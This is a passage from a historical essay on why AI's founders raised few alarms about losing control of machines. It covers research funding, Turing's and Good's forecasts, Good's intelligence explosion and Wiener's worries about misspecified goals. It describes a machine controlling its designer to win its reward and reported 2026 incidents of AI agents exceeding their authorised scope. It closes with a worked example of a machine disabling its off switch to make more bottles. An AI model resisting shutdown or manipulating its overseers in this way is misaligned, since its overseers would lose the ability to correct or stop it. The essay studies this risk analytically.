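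This answer works for a flood and fairly describes a lot of bad software, but the broom can stop when things go wrong only if somebody has told it what "wrong" means. Newell had just retold "The Monkey's Paw", the story Wiener had used about a wish for £200. The paw fails even though it is intelligent enough to find an ingenious way to deliver exactly £200, and more intelligence would only give it more ways to choose from. Newell counted the tale among those that trouble people, but his answer to the apprentice does not deal with it.

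The other half-fallacy was that technology always does too much harm. Newell admitted that it often had, noting that loggers had stripped the hillsides of Western Pennsylvania three times in forty years. He argued that computers were different because each improvement let them do the same work with less material and energy, and because they could also help people keep track of other resources. He had evidence for this, although total consumption can still rise if people use much more computing as it gets cheaper.

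Newell called these only half-fallacies, because the happy ending would not come automatically and "we must earn it". He gave no further argument that people would get through the trials on the way, and said only that it was his "faith" that they could. It would be unfair to demand more from a talk at a party, and he was more open than most people about which of his beliefs he could not prove.

### Weizenbaum's charge and McCarthy's reply

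Also in 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, accused his own field of moral carelessness. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that psychiatrists suggested similar programs might treat patients. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not do some things even if they can. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), described the book's subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do. According to a review summarised in RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, Weizenbaum also thought some kinds of research ought not to be done at all.

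One of Weizenbaum's examples had little to do with AI. According to a lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think moral opposition was enough, so they looked for a technical alternative and suggested the widespread use of landmines. They may have sincerely wanted to reduce the harm, but Weizenbaum objected that they had treated a moral question as a technical one. If he was right, solving more problems is not good in itself, because some problems are the wrong ones to solve.

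According to the University of St Andrews slide, Weizenbaum objected to some uses of AI but did not deny that it was possible. In the book he said that he could see no limit in principle to how intelligent a machine might become, but he thought that its intelligence, however great, would always be alien to human concerns. This is close to Neisser's worry about shallow motives, and someone could have turned it into a warning about machines with harmful goals. Weizenbaum mostly used it to argue that machines should not replace people in work that calls for human understanding, such as judging or counselling.

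In a hostile review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy found Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it, and Weizenbaum called that claim "indecent". McCarthy also thought one of the book's main points was that computers could never reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum protested that his main point, if he had one, was that no single way of seeing the world, whether from computing, science, religion or politics, is enough to understand it.

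Others in the field were more generous to Weizenbaum's book. Ben Kuipers, who was at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote to McCarthy that his review was very well done, but enclosed some notes on what was good in the book. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Kuipers found important concerns that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" had obscured. Buchanan thought that even readers who were not alarmed could use the book's challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. McCarthy and Weizenbaum never reconciled. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy said that he had already dealt with Weizenbaum's views "at more than sufficient length" in his review.

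Their quarrel was mainly about what people should do with computers, and about whether treating people as information processors degrades them. But near the end of his review, McCarthy also listed the worries about computers that he considered genuine, including what motivations an intelligent machine would have and whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. He answered that a machine would have whatever motivations people chose to give it, and that its makers should begin by having it only answer questions. He said they should ask it for a full picture of what different actions would lead to, not just for a way to reach a fixed goal regardless of side effects.

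This is a fairly good precaution against goal misspecification, and it shows that McCarthy did not think just any intelligent machine would be beneficial. Four years earlier, he had written to Michie that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He thought people could avoid this by working out how intelligence operates and programming it deliberately. He also told Michie that they should go ahead because humanity had too many urgent technological problems to refuse any method that might help. Good went further and believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine.

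McCarthy expected good results only under certain conditions, and he gave reasons, although the ones that survive come from 1972 and later. Simon gave his reasons in the 1960s, when his forecasts were boldest, and argued seriously that people would keep their jobs and grow richer. He assumed that the machines would keep working for people, and anyone raising an alarm would have had to question that first. It is less clear that Minsky expected good results. He wrote in 1966 that intellectually superior beings would utterly change our lives, but he did not say that the change would be for the better.

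## Did they have reasons to promise much and warn little?

The explanations so far assume that the founders said what they believed. But most of them relied on outside funding for their research, which suggests a less charitable explanation. A researcher who needs a grant has an obvious reason to say that his field will soon do wonderful things and to leave out that it may end badly.

One of the two charges in this explanation is that the founders, to promote their work, publicly predicted machines sooner than they really expected them. In that case, their letters and unguarded remarks should be more cautious than their speeches, and their boldest forecasts should appear where money was at stake. If the charge is true, it explains much of why they raised no alarm, since they had no need to take precautions against machines they did not expect.

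The other, more serious charge is that the founders saw a danger and hid it to promote their work. If they did, we would expect them to have worried in private about things they left out of print, and to have spoken more freely when they had less to lose.

### Who paid for the work

The first funding was private and modest. The founders asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for the Dartmouth meeting. They got $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. The foundation's officials were sceptical at first, and one of them pushed McCarthy and Shannon to invite a wider range of people.

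Simon and Newell already had military support. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist through RAND, and much of the programming took place there, on a computer the Air Force had also paid for. Until the early 1960s, most of the money for their work came from the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research. From about 1961, the National Institute of Mental Health also funded their work on computer simulation.

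At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started with a spoken agreement. The director of a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, McCarthy recalled, they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's six mathematics students.

The sums became much larger after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing. Its Project MAC at MIT had a budget of $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. That third, roughly $770,000, was about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant each year. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, compares the money's arrival to a film gag in which somebody opens a door and a flood pours out. Newell later said that nothing like it had been "in our wildest imaginings".

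The office's first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, had written in 1960 about people and computers working together. He justified spending on AI as a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which officers use to follow a battle and give orders. In practice he and his successors asked very little of the researchers. The National Research Council says that Project MAC's AI budget came with few specific objectives, and that for the first ten to fifteen years McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' research as essentially free from immediate applications. Skinner thinks this freedom was the essential part of what ARPA gave the field.

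Licklider does not seem to have needed a bold forecast to fund research. In his 1960 paper, he reasoned that the Air Force estimate of 1980 left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Having published so wide a range, he was unlikely to refuse money to a researcher who admitted not knowing the date.

Not every sponsor liked hearing about thinking machines. IBM had helped start the field, and Samuel and Rochester both worked there, but the company's interest cooled. An internal report from around 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

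### Testimony that the field exaggerated

The best-known admission comes from Patrick Winston, who followed Minsky as director of MIT's AI laboratory. In 1982 he told *Fortune* that back when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." According to Muehlhauser, companies had become excited about AI again, and Winston worried that romantic expectations would lead to another great disappointment. This context makes the remark more believable, because he was admitting something that made his own field look bad when he could have enjoyed the attention.

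Hans Moravec, the roboticist who reported McCarthy's ten-year goal, said that researchers had promised ARPA far too much at the beginning and delivered considerably less. He said they then felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more." *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes his account at length from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI.

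Suppose a laboratory promises a program that understands 1,000 words of English, and after three years it has one that understands 100. An honest new proposal might be for 300. But that is less than the sponsor thought it had already paid for, so the laboratory offers 2,000. This can happen without anyone being unusually dishonest, and each round makes it harder to stop.

Moravec's memory of how it ended is less reliable. He recalled that ARPA decided to teach some of these people a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". The National Research Council says that ARPA demanded more reports and more tangible results after 1969, but that funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not fall much. Both accounts may be partly right, because ARPA moved money out of robotics, Moravec's own field, in the mid-1970s, and the cuts he saw may have been worse than average.

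Winston and Moravec give good evidence that researchers exaggerated in grant proposals, but neither shows that this produced the founders' famous forecasts. Winston was talking about a time when money was hard to get, which does not sound like the mid-1960s, when ARPA was generous and undemanding. He became director in 1972, after Simon and Minsky had made their boldest forecasts. Moravec's story begins with promises to ARPA, but Simon made his forecasts of 1957 and 1960 before ARPA's computing office existed. The story explains why promises grew after the first one, but not why the first was already much too optimistic.

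Garvey thinks that promotion explains the first promises too. He calls all the pioneers "consummate promise makers" and argues that the 1957 predictions led ARPA to pay attention to AI and then to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels. The Operations Research Society, which heard the predictions, had close ties to the military. But the Air Force was already paying Simon and Newell, ARPA did not exist until 1958, and the large sums arrived only after 1962. The predictions may have helped by making the field famous. It is harder to believe that Simon made them to attract funding, since Newell was surprised when the money came.

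The audiences do not fit the charge very well either:

| Forecast | Who mainly paid for the work | Who heard or read it |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Air Force and Office of Naval Research | Operations researchers, at a banquet and in their journal |
| Simon, 1960 | Air Force and Office of Naval Research | Readers of a business school's anniversary volume |
| Minsky, 1967 | ARPA | Readers of a textbook on the theory of computation |

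Minsky's 1967 forecast appeared on the second page of a textbook, an unlikely place to try to impress the Pentagon. The Dartmouth proposal asked for money but gave no date for human-level machines. However, Minsky's forecasts became more confident between 1961 and 1967, as ARPA's money transformed his laboratory. He may have been responding to the money or to the better programs it paid for, and the timing fits both explanations.

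### The argument with John Pierce

In 1961 John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave a lecture on computers. He began by admitting he was no expert, and he described some of the limitations of existing programs. In the discussion afterwards, which Muehlhauser reproduces in part, McCarthy and Minsky tried to make him more optimistic.

McCarthy accepted what Pierce had said about present uses of computers but called his general picture "almost completely false". He thought Pierce had described the machines as if they would stay as they were, and had relied on practices that were in some cases already obsolete. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and replied point by point.

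Minsky then said that in two years the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, had gone from solving easy problems to solving problems an order of magnitude harder, with no change to the machine. He thought a 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. He also offered to bet that with the right program it could read printed letters faster than a human, and eventually handwriting too. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as a 704.

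Minsky's bets had no deadline, so he could never lose them. Pierce noticed this weakness and asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He said it was "good clean fun" to talk about things that nobody can prove will not happen.

This is some evidence that McCarthy and Minsky believed what they said in public. They were arguing technical points with Pierce, a well-informed sceptic who was not paying for their work and could embarrass them in front of an audience. Minsky also qualified his claim about the 704 with "although I doubt it", which a salesman would have left out. But people also defend public positions out of pride, and the opinions of men like Pierce mattered to the field. Pierce later chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the American government to cancel its funding for machine translation.

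Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, took part in the same discussion and sided more with Pierce. He said that attempts to simulate thinking had only partly succeeded, and that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer from any that existed. Two years later he compared the field to drilling for oil, with many dry holes, a few gushers and a lot of unfinished wells.

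Shannon and Pierce, who did not run AI laboratories, were more cautious than McCarthy and Minsky, who did. The anonymous answers to the 1972 poll were also more cautious than the founders' famous statements. The founders may have inflated their predictions, but the difference could also have arisen if they believed everything they said. People who expect quick success are more likely to devote their careers to a subject, and sponsors may prefer to fund them. The field's leaders would then be more optimistic than the average expert, and too optimistic as it turned out.

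### What Simon said in private

Simon's private statements are a better test because there are more of them. *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his memoir, describes him telling his students in January 1956, "Over the Christmas holiday, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." That October he wrote to Bertrand Russell that their program's proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica* had involved "genuine 'discovery.'" Russell replied that he wished he and Whitehead had known a machine could do it before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand".

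Simon told the students and Russell much the same thing in 1956 as he told the operations researchers a year later, that machines could already think and create. Neither the students nor Russell could give him a grant, so the match is some evidence that he was sincere. It is imperfect evidence, because a letter to a famous philosopher is also a kind of publicity, and both 1956 remarks are about what the Logic Theorist had already done, not what machines would do by 1967. Still, these remarks show no sign that Simon privately had a more modest opinion of his program.

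Nor does it appear in the letters and e-mails Simon sent late in life to Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, who had written a paper on the history of the idea that the mind is a computer. Simon objected to their subtitle, which called the idea a metaphor. He told them that he regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, just as he regarded the equations of physics as physical theories. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also suggest that he and Newell might have had a tactical reason to stress their debts to earlier psychologists in a 1958 paper, since a radical break with the past could have got it rejected. Simon denied this, saying the emphasis was "not a ploy, but a genuine attempt" to connect his and Newell's work with what came before. His denial proves little, but it is consistent with the rest of his correspondence.

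Simon and Newell explained their motives in their 1958 reply to Bellman. In a phrase that Garvey quotes, they wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society to concern themselves" with developments they judged to be only a decade away, and they presented this as a scientist's duty. Garvey reads the reply as part of a successful sales campaign, and they were certainly seeking attention. The reply also shows that they took their ten-year forecast seriously enough to think other people should prepare.

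In 1998, forty years later, Simon still stood by the predictions in his exchange with Rapaport. He said that they had nothing to do with the Turing test, and that anyone who wanted the reasons for them should read the whole article. By then he had a Turing Award and a Nobel prize, and computing no longer needed advertising. If he had inflated the predictions to raise money, he could safely have said so, as Winston had. So there is fairly good evidence that researchers in the field exaggerated in their grant proposals, but only weak evidence that Simon exaggerated his predictions.

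### Did money keep them quiet?

The founders did have reasons to avoid frightening people. A warning that machines might take over would have confirmed suspicions that their work was sinister and their field barely respectable. Skinner writes that after the Second World War the idea of making machines think struck many people as disturbed, and often as sinister or morally bad. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery."

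It is less clear that the sponsors would have minded. The Air Force and ARPA spent much of their money on things designed to be dangerous, and the Pentagon does not usually abandon a technology because it could do harm. A machine that might not obey orders would have been more worrying, particularly in a command-and-control system, but a general who heard about that problem could have paid somebody to solve it.

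Wiener had publicly refused to do military research since 1947 because he distrusted what soldiers would do with his work. In the 1950s he warned about learning machines more loudly than anyone else, while the men who took military money stayed calm. This contrast seems to support the charge that the money discouraged warnings, but the same distrust may have led Wiener both to refuse the money and to give the warnings. If so, we cannot conclude that a grant would have silenced him.

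The founders' publications are hard to reconcile with the idea that they hid their fears. While ARPA was paying for his laboratory, Minsky asked in *Scientific American* whether we could keep control of intelligent machines. If he had feared for his funding, he would have been unlikely to raise the question in a magazine with so many readers. ARPA went on supporting MIT for years afterwards. In their 1958 reply, Simon and Newell claimed a duty to tell society's leaders about important developments. If they had thought that one of these developments might turn against people, staying silent would have broken the duty they had just announced.

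Of the founders, McCarthy came closest to worrying in private. In 1972 he mentioned the danger of careless self-improving systems to Michie but not to the public. Yet four years later he published his own list of worries in his review of Weizenbaum's book. Nothing suggests that the delay had to do with money. He thought the existing attempts were too primitive to be dangerous, which is enough to explain why he didn't write an article about them.

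Samuel is the most plausible example of a founder with an interest in reassuring people. When he replied to Wiener in 1960, he worked for IBM, which wanted managers to buy computers and feel comfortable with them. It would have suited the company if people accepted his argument. But Samuel seems to have been sincere, though he was wrong. He still held to the argument in 1981, long after he had left IBM, in a letter and drafts that would not have helped sell computers.

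Shannon is a useful comparison because he had not made the bold promises. In 1963 he asked what we will do if machines get smarter than we are and start to take over. Judging by "the I.Q. level of machines now in existence", he thought we would not face that problem for a long time, if ever. That forecast explains his calm without any financial motive. Simon and Minsky predicted human-level machines within a generation, so their forecasts can't explain their calm in the same way, which is why someone looking for their motives might suspect money.

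### When fear raises money

Fear was very good for AI fund-raising in the early 1980s, contrary to what the charge of suppression assumes. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, wanted to revive American AI after the disappointments of the 1970s. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation, a ten-year, $500 million project to build new computers and AI software. Feigenbaum praised the project in a speech in Tokyo. Then, according to Garvey, he went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

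Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued in a 1983 book that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and leave America as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They said a large national project was essential to American defence. ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced a billion-dollar programme the same year. Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Garvey quotes a participant at a conference on the DARPA programme who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

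Garvey concludes that for a fund-raiser "a threat is just as good as a promise". This is true of the Japanese threat, but Feigenbaum was worried that somebody else would own the machines, not that they would misbehave, and his remedy was to build them faster. A founder could have used that argument without mentioning loss of control, so it does not quite show that a warning about losing control would have attracted funding.

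The heads of AI companies in 2026 come closer to showing that people who need money can still warn of danger, because they warn about the machines themselves. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI across the industry, and he called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. That same month Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Both men forecast very powerful machines and need far more money than Simon or Minsky ever did.

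Some critics think the warnings are a form of promotion. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. The suspicion is reasonable, because investors can take a warning that a product could be dangerous as a sign that it is powerful, and rich companies can follow safety rules more easily than small rivals can. The people who gave the warnings have also not always acted on them. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

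Some of the caution has cost money, though. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that only wanted to sound impressive could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that summer, and after such an incident, delaying a product may be cheaper than risking another attack.

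The founders' need for money cannot by itself explain their silence, because people who need it even more have raised the alarm. This holds whether or not the critics are right. If they are right, needing money can lead people to warn, and if they are wrong, it has at least not stopped those people from warning.

The motive might still help explain the founders' silence when combined with the circumstances of the time. Amodei's readers have used machines that write programs and hold conversations, so a warning from him is about a product they know. In the 1960s the machines played checkers, and the same warning might have sounded ridiculous to the people who awarded grants. Even in the 1970s, Michie could not find £4,000 for a study of the dangers. The founders therefore had little to gain by warning anybody, which would have been reason enough for a founder who thought the danger remote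 to keep quiet. Someone who thought it close and serious would have needed a stronger reason, and ARPA, which asked for little, does not seem to have asked for silence.

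## How did others who expected thinking machines judge the danger?

Some of the founders' contemporaries, who read the same papers and saw the same programs, judged the danger very differently. Their worry makes it harder to explain the founders' calm by the fact that computers were slow and few people had used one.

Whether these people expected human-level machines within a few decades had little to do with whether they thought people might lose control of machines. This may be surprising, because a danger ten years away is harder to ignore than one fifty years away.

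### Turing's broadcast

In May and June 1951 five British computer pioneers gave talks on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious listeners. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) found that the speakers repeatedly assured listeners that their work was not leading to "electronic brains". The first speaker, Douglas Hartree, said that a machine carries out its programmer's instructions "literally and blindly". He quoted Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Samuel told Wiener much the same thing in 1960.

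Turing spoke third and offered no such assurance. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) he agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but said we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be. A seed grows even if the person who planted it doesn't understand germination. This is a good answer to the argument Samuel later made.

Turing expected thinking machines because a digital computer with the right program and enough storage can imitate any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a computer could imitate it too. He admitted people could reasonably challenge these assumptions. He also thought this would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and nobody knew how to write the program. Still, he thought that by the end of the century a machine would probably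 answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely hard to tell from a man.

Towards the end of the talk he asked what would become of us if machines thought more intelligently than we do. Even if we kept them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. Pigs or rats might also supersede us in theory, but we have lived beside them for so long that nobody worries about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". He said that speakers on this subject usually offered comfort by naming something no machine could ever do, but that he could offer none.

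In another talk from about the same time, he went further. Supposing for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he said they would probably soon outstrip us, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Historians disagree about whether he meant the whole passage as a joke or as satire with a serious point. In the same talk he teased intellectuals who feared for their jobs, promising them plenty of work trying to understand what the machines were saying. He may even have liked the idea of humanity being humbled. He gave listeners no advice beyond his passing mention of the power switch. Like Minsky fifteen years later, he noticed the danger but didn't raise an alarm.

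The broadcast seems not to have frightened people much, judging by the only review Jones could find. In that review, Martin Armstrong wrote in *The Listener* that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but only because he thought it misused the word "think". Bellman later made a similar complaint about Simon's banquet talk.

### Good's explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, is probably the most useful person to compare with Simon and Minsky, because his forecasts were at least as bold as theirs. In December 1958 he lectured at a research laboratory of IBM, Samuel's employer, which printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about perceptrons, networks of simple artificial nerve cells that learn to classify patterns. On the last page of the text, he discussed the consequences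 of success.

He supposed that somebody built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. This might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. "The important thing", he wrote, "will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

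Good also thought that an artificial brain would probably not be very useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He considered work on programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers especially important because they could lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good's warning probably counts as an alarm, since he said in print that machines might exterminate us and named things to do beforehand. But it was a very quiet one, confined to two paragraphs at the end of a technical lecture. Simon and Minsky could also have accepted everything he said without changing their work, because the founders were already writing programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers, as he suggested.

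His dates slipped over the next decade. Muehlhauser collected the later ones:

| Year | What Good was forecasting | His guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

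Good's first guess amounts to 13 to 30 years. It assumed that the brain would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, he moved his predicted date 16 years later.

Good explained the 1978 date in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then probably require only spending many times as much, and a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He put the cost at about $500 million and said this could be off by a factor of ten either way.

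He was also impatient with the saying that, except when it goes wrong, a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. He called this a cliché that had been useful when computers were new but had "begun to wear thin" now that programs could play checkers and find better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

The essay is more cheerful than the lecture. Good wrote that machines could give useful political and economic advice if people "properly 'motivated'" them. He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives by pointing out that a homing missile behaves as if it had one. He worried that rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference ("Oracles of the world unite!") and decide to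 join together.

Some of this was clearly a joke, but one of his solutions is alarming. He noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better machine to replace it, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This would remove the machine's objection, but the machine would still be selfish and would now be larger.

### The 1965 argument

Good gave the best-known version of his reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined the ultraintelligent machine there and wrote that once such a machine could design better ones, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

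"Unquestionably" is too strong, because whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the design problems get harder, and nobody in 1965 could have known that. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. If every design is equally difficult, the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole series is over within four years. If each design is twice as difficult as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and a new machine appears every two years. If each is three times as difficult, the second design takes three years and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows down.

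Good concluded that people would need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to control it. That condition assumes most of the problem is already solved, because an unwilling machine's advice would be worthless. McCarthy's plan to ask a human-level machine how best to use it has the same weakness, but Good at least stated docility as a condition that might not be met. In the next sentences, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes, he wrote that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

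People often quote Good's argument without its condition. Gizmodo points out that they also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, where Good wrote that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He seems to have thought people needed better advice than they could give themselves. In 1962 he had imagined machines making giant strides in medicine every month and offering a possible route to world government.

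Good saw the danger about as clearly as anyone did, and still wanted people to build the machine soon. Someone who believes that humanity will probably not survive without such a machine can accept a considerable risk that it will turn out badly. If the founders had shared this belief, they could have been worried and still not have campaigned for a slowdown. McCarthy made a similar case to Michie in 1972, but Simon and Minsky do not seem to have defended their work in this way.

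### Critics who expected less of machines

Other people worried about machines that they considered rather stupid. Wiener's main fear was that people would give a machine the wrong goal. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he was asked whether machines might come to learn more than people, and he said they certainly would not for a long time, if ever. But when asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger of it unless people took a realistic attitude.

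He blamed intellectual laziness. He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike'", his name for the machine. If people ended up less smart than their machines, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. He estimated that people used computers intelligently in a tenth of cases, and said that many of the other uses were attempts to buy intelligence that wasn't there. For military decisions, he wanted systems that would show what would happen if the button were pushed in various circumstances, and when not to push it. Twelve years later, McCarthy similarly proposed that people begin with machines that only answer questions.

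In the same issue, the magazine asked Robert Fano whether anyone should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano directed Project MAC, which paid for much of Minsky's research. He said that stopping such things was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should build dams to control the flow. But he placed the danger in the user, comparing the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in the hands of an irresponsible person. His comparison leaves out Wiener's case, in which responsible people sincerely give a machine the wrong instructions.

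Neisser, the psychologist who called computers "shallowly motivated", thought that human intelligence grows along with the rest of a person's life and cannot be separated from emotion, Burck reported in 1964. He also thought that people serve many motives at once, even when they think they are concentrating on a single thing, and he did not believe that a programmer could simply add all these motives to a problem-solving program. A human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, but Neisser thought people could count on a computer only in situations its programmer had anticipated.

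Neisser feared that people would give broad responsibilities to machines that remained narrow. A founder who expected machines to acquire the full range of human abilities could have regarded this as a temporary problem. But a machine might learn everything about human motives without sharing any of them. It would then deal very well with unexpected circumstances in pursuing its own narrow goal. Neisser's worry would be more serious in that case, because such a machine would also be harder to stop.

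Johnson and Kobler, writing in *Science*, thought computers encouraged people's existing habit of escaping responsibility. According to Burck, they pointed out that a machine gives a neat, consistent judgment without hesitation or emotional involvement, and that this tempts people to skip the question of values. Even scientists who knew the machines' limits might come to trust them with every kind of problem because they were so useful on narrow ones.

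Johnson and Kobler accepted that computer use would inevitably grow, and said the need for caution would grow with it. Until people could work out more exactly what they wanted from the machines, the two wanted real human judgment to stand between automatic decision systems and human affairs. Their public call for precautions was much clearer than anything the founders published in those years. But the danger they described was misuse, and their advice would have applied just as well if nobody ever built a human-level machine.

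Shannon, by contrast, was calm because he thought a takeover was a long way off. Simon and Minsky could not give that reason, since they expected human-level machines within a generation. Turing, however, thought that even a danger as much as a thousand years away could make us anxious.

### What separates the worried from the calm?

With the founders added, the two questions give this result:

| | Saw a danger of losing control | Saw none, or none that mattered yet |
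|---|---|---|
| **Expected human-level machines within a few decades** | Good, Minsky | Simon |
| **Expected them later, or gave no clear date** | Turing, Wiener, Neisser, Johnson and Kobler | Shannon, Samuel |

Some of these placements are rough. Turing's forecast for typed conversation was about fifty years, which some people would call a few decades. Neisser, Johnson and Kobler feared that people would give control to machines, while Turing and Good thought machines might take it. Simon ended his 1957 talk with a hope about people's aims, not about keeping control of machines. Minsky is in the same box as Good, although Minsky proposed no precautions.

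Even so, the table shows that forecasts did not determine who worried. Wiener expected much less of machines than Simon did but was far more frightened of them. Doubting machines' abilities can be a reason to worry if other people are about to trust them with decisions in a nuclear war.

The two sides can't be told apart by their training either. Turing and Wiener were mathematicians, but so was McCarthy. Neisser was a psychologist, and Simon spent much of his career on psychology. Turing, Good and Michie had all been wartime codebreakers and shared an interest in where machine intelligence would lead, perhaps only because they had talked about it with each other.

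Distance from the laboratories is a weak explanation for why some people worried. Of those who did, only Minsky ran a laboratory devoted to AI, but the others were not far away. Wiener taught at MIT, where Minsky worked. Good delivered his warning about extermination at IBM, and in his 1962 essay he cited Samuel's checkers paper and called Minsky's 1961 article an excellent survey. Turing was using the Manchester computer for his own research when he gave his broadcast. The founders may not have read Good or heard Turing, but Samuel certainly read Wiener.

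A stake in building the machines, more than distance or training, set the calm people apart. Someone who spends every day trying to make a program work is likely to think of failure as the program not working. Critics who didn't have to fix the programs had more time to consider what would happen if the programs worked. This difference is plausible, but there are too few people here to test it, and Minsky is a clear exception.

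### The idea that nobody had worked out

The people who worried also did not explain in general why a machine with a harmless goal would try to gain power or resist being switched off, a point that later writers consider central. They could say that a machine might have the wrong goal, or that machines might take control, but without that explanation, Samuel's claim that machines have no will of their own sounded like a complete answer.

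Omohundro (2008) worked out the missing explanation, and Bostrom later developed it. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. A sufficiently capable machine will therefore tend to seek these things even if nobody told it to.

Wiener's bottle factory illustrates this if we imagine a more capable machine running it. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 bottles a day, has 30 days left to run, and its only goal is to make as many bottles as possible. It estimates a one-in-two chance that the owner will switch it off after ten days. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to make 20,000 bottles, the average of 10,000 and 30,000. If it spends one day disabling the switch, it will make 29,000 in the remaining 29. It therefore disables the switch, even though it neither fears death nor dislikes its owner.

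Paying closer attention could have saved the owner in Wiener's version, but it may make things worse in the new one, because the more likely he is to use the switch, the more the machine gains by disabling it. Omohundro made the same point about locking up a machine's hardware to prevent it from improving itself. He wrote that to an intelligent system, such impediments "just become problems to solve".

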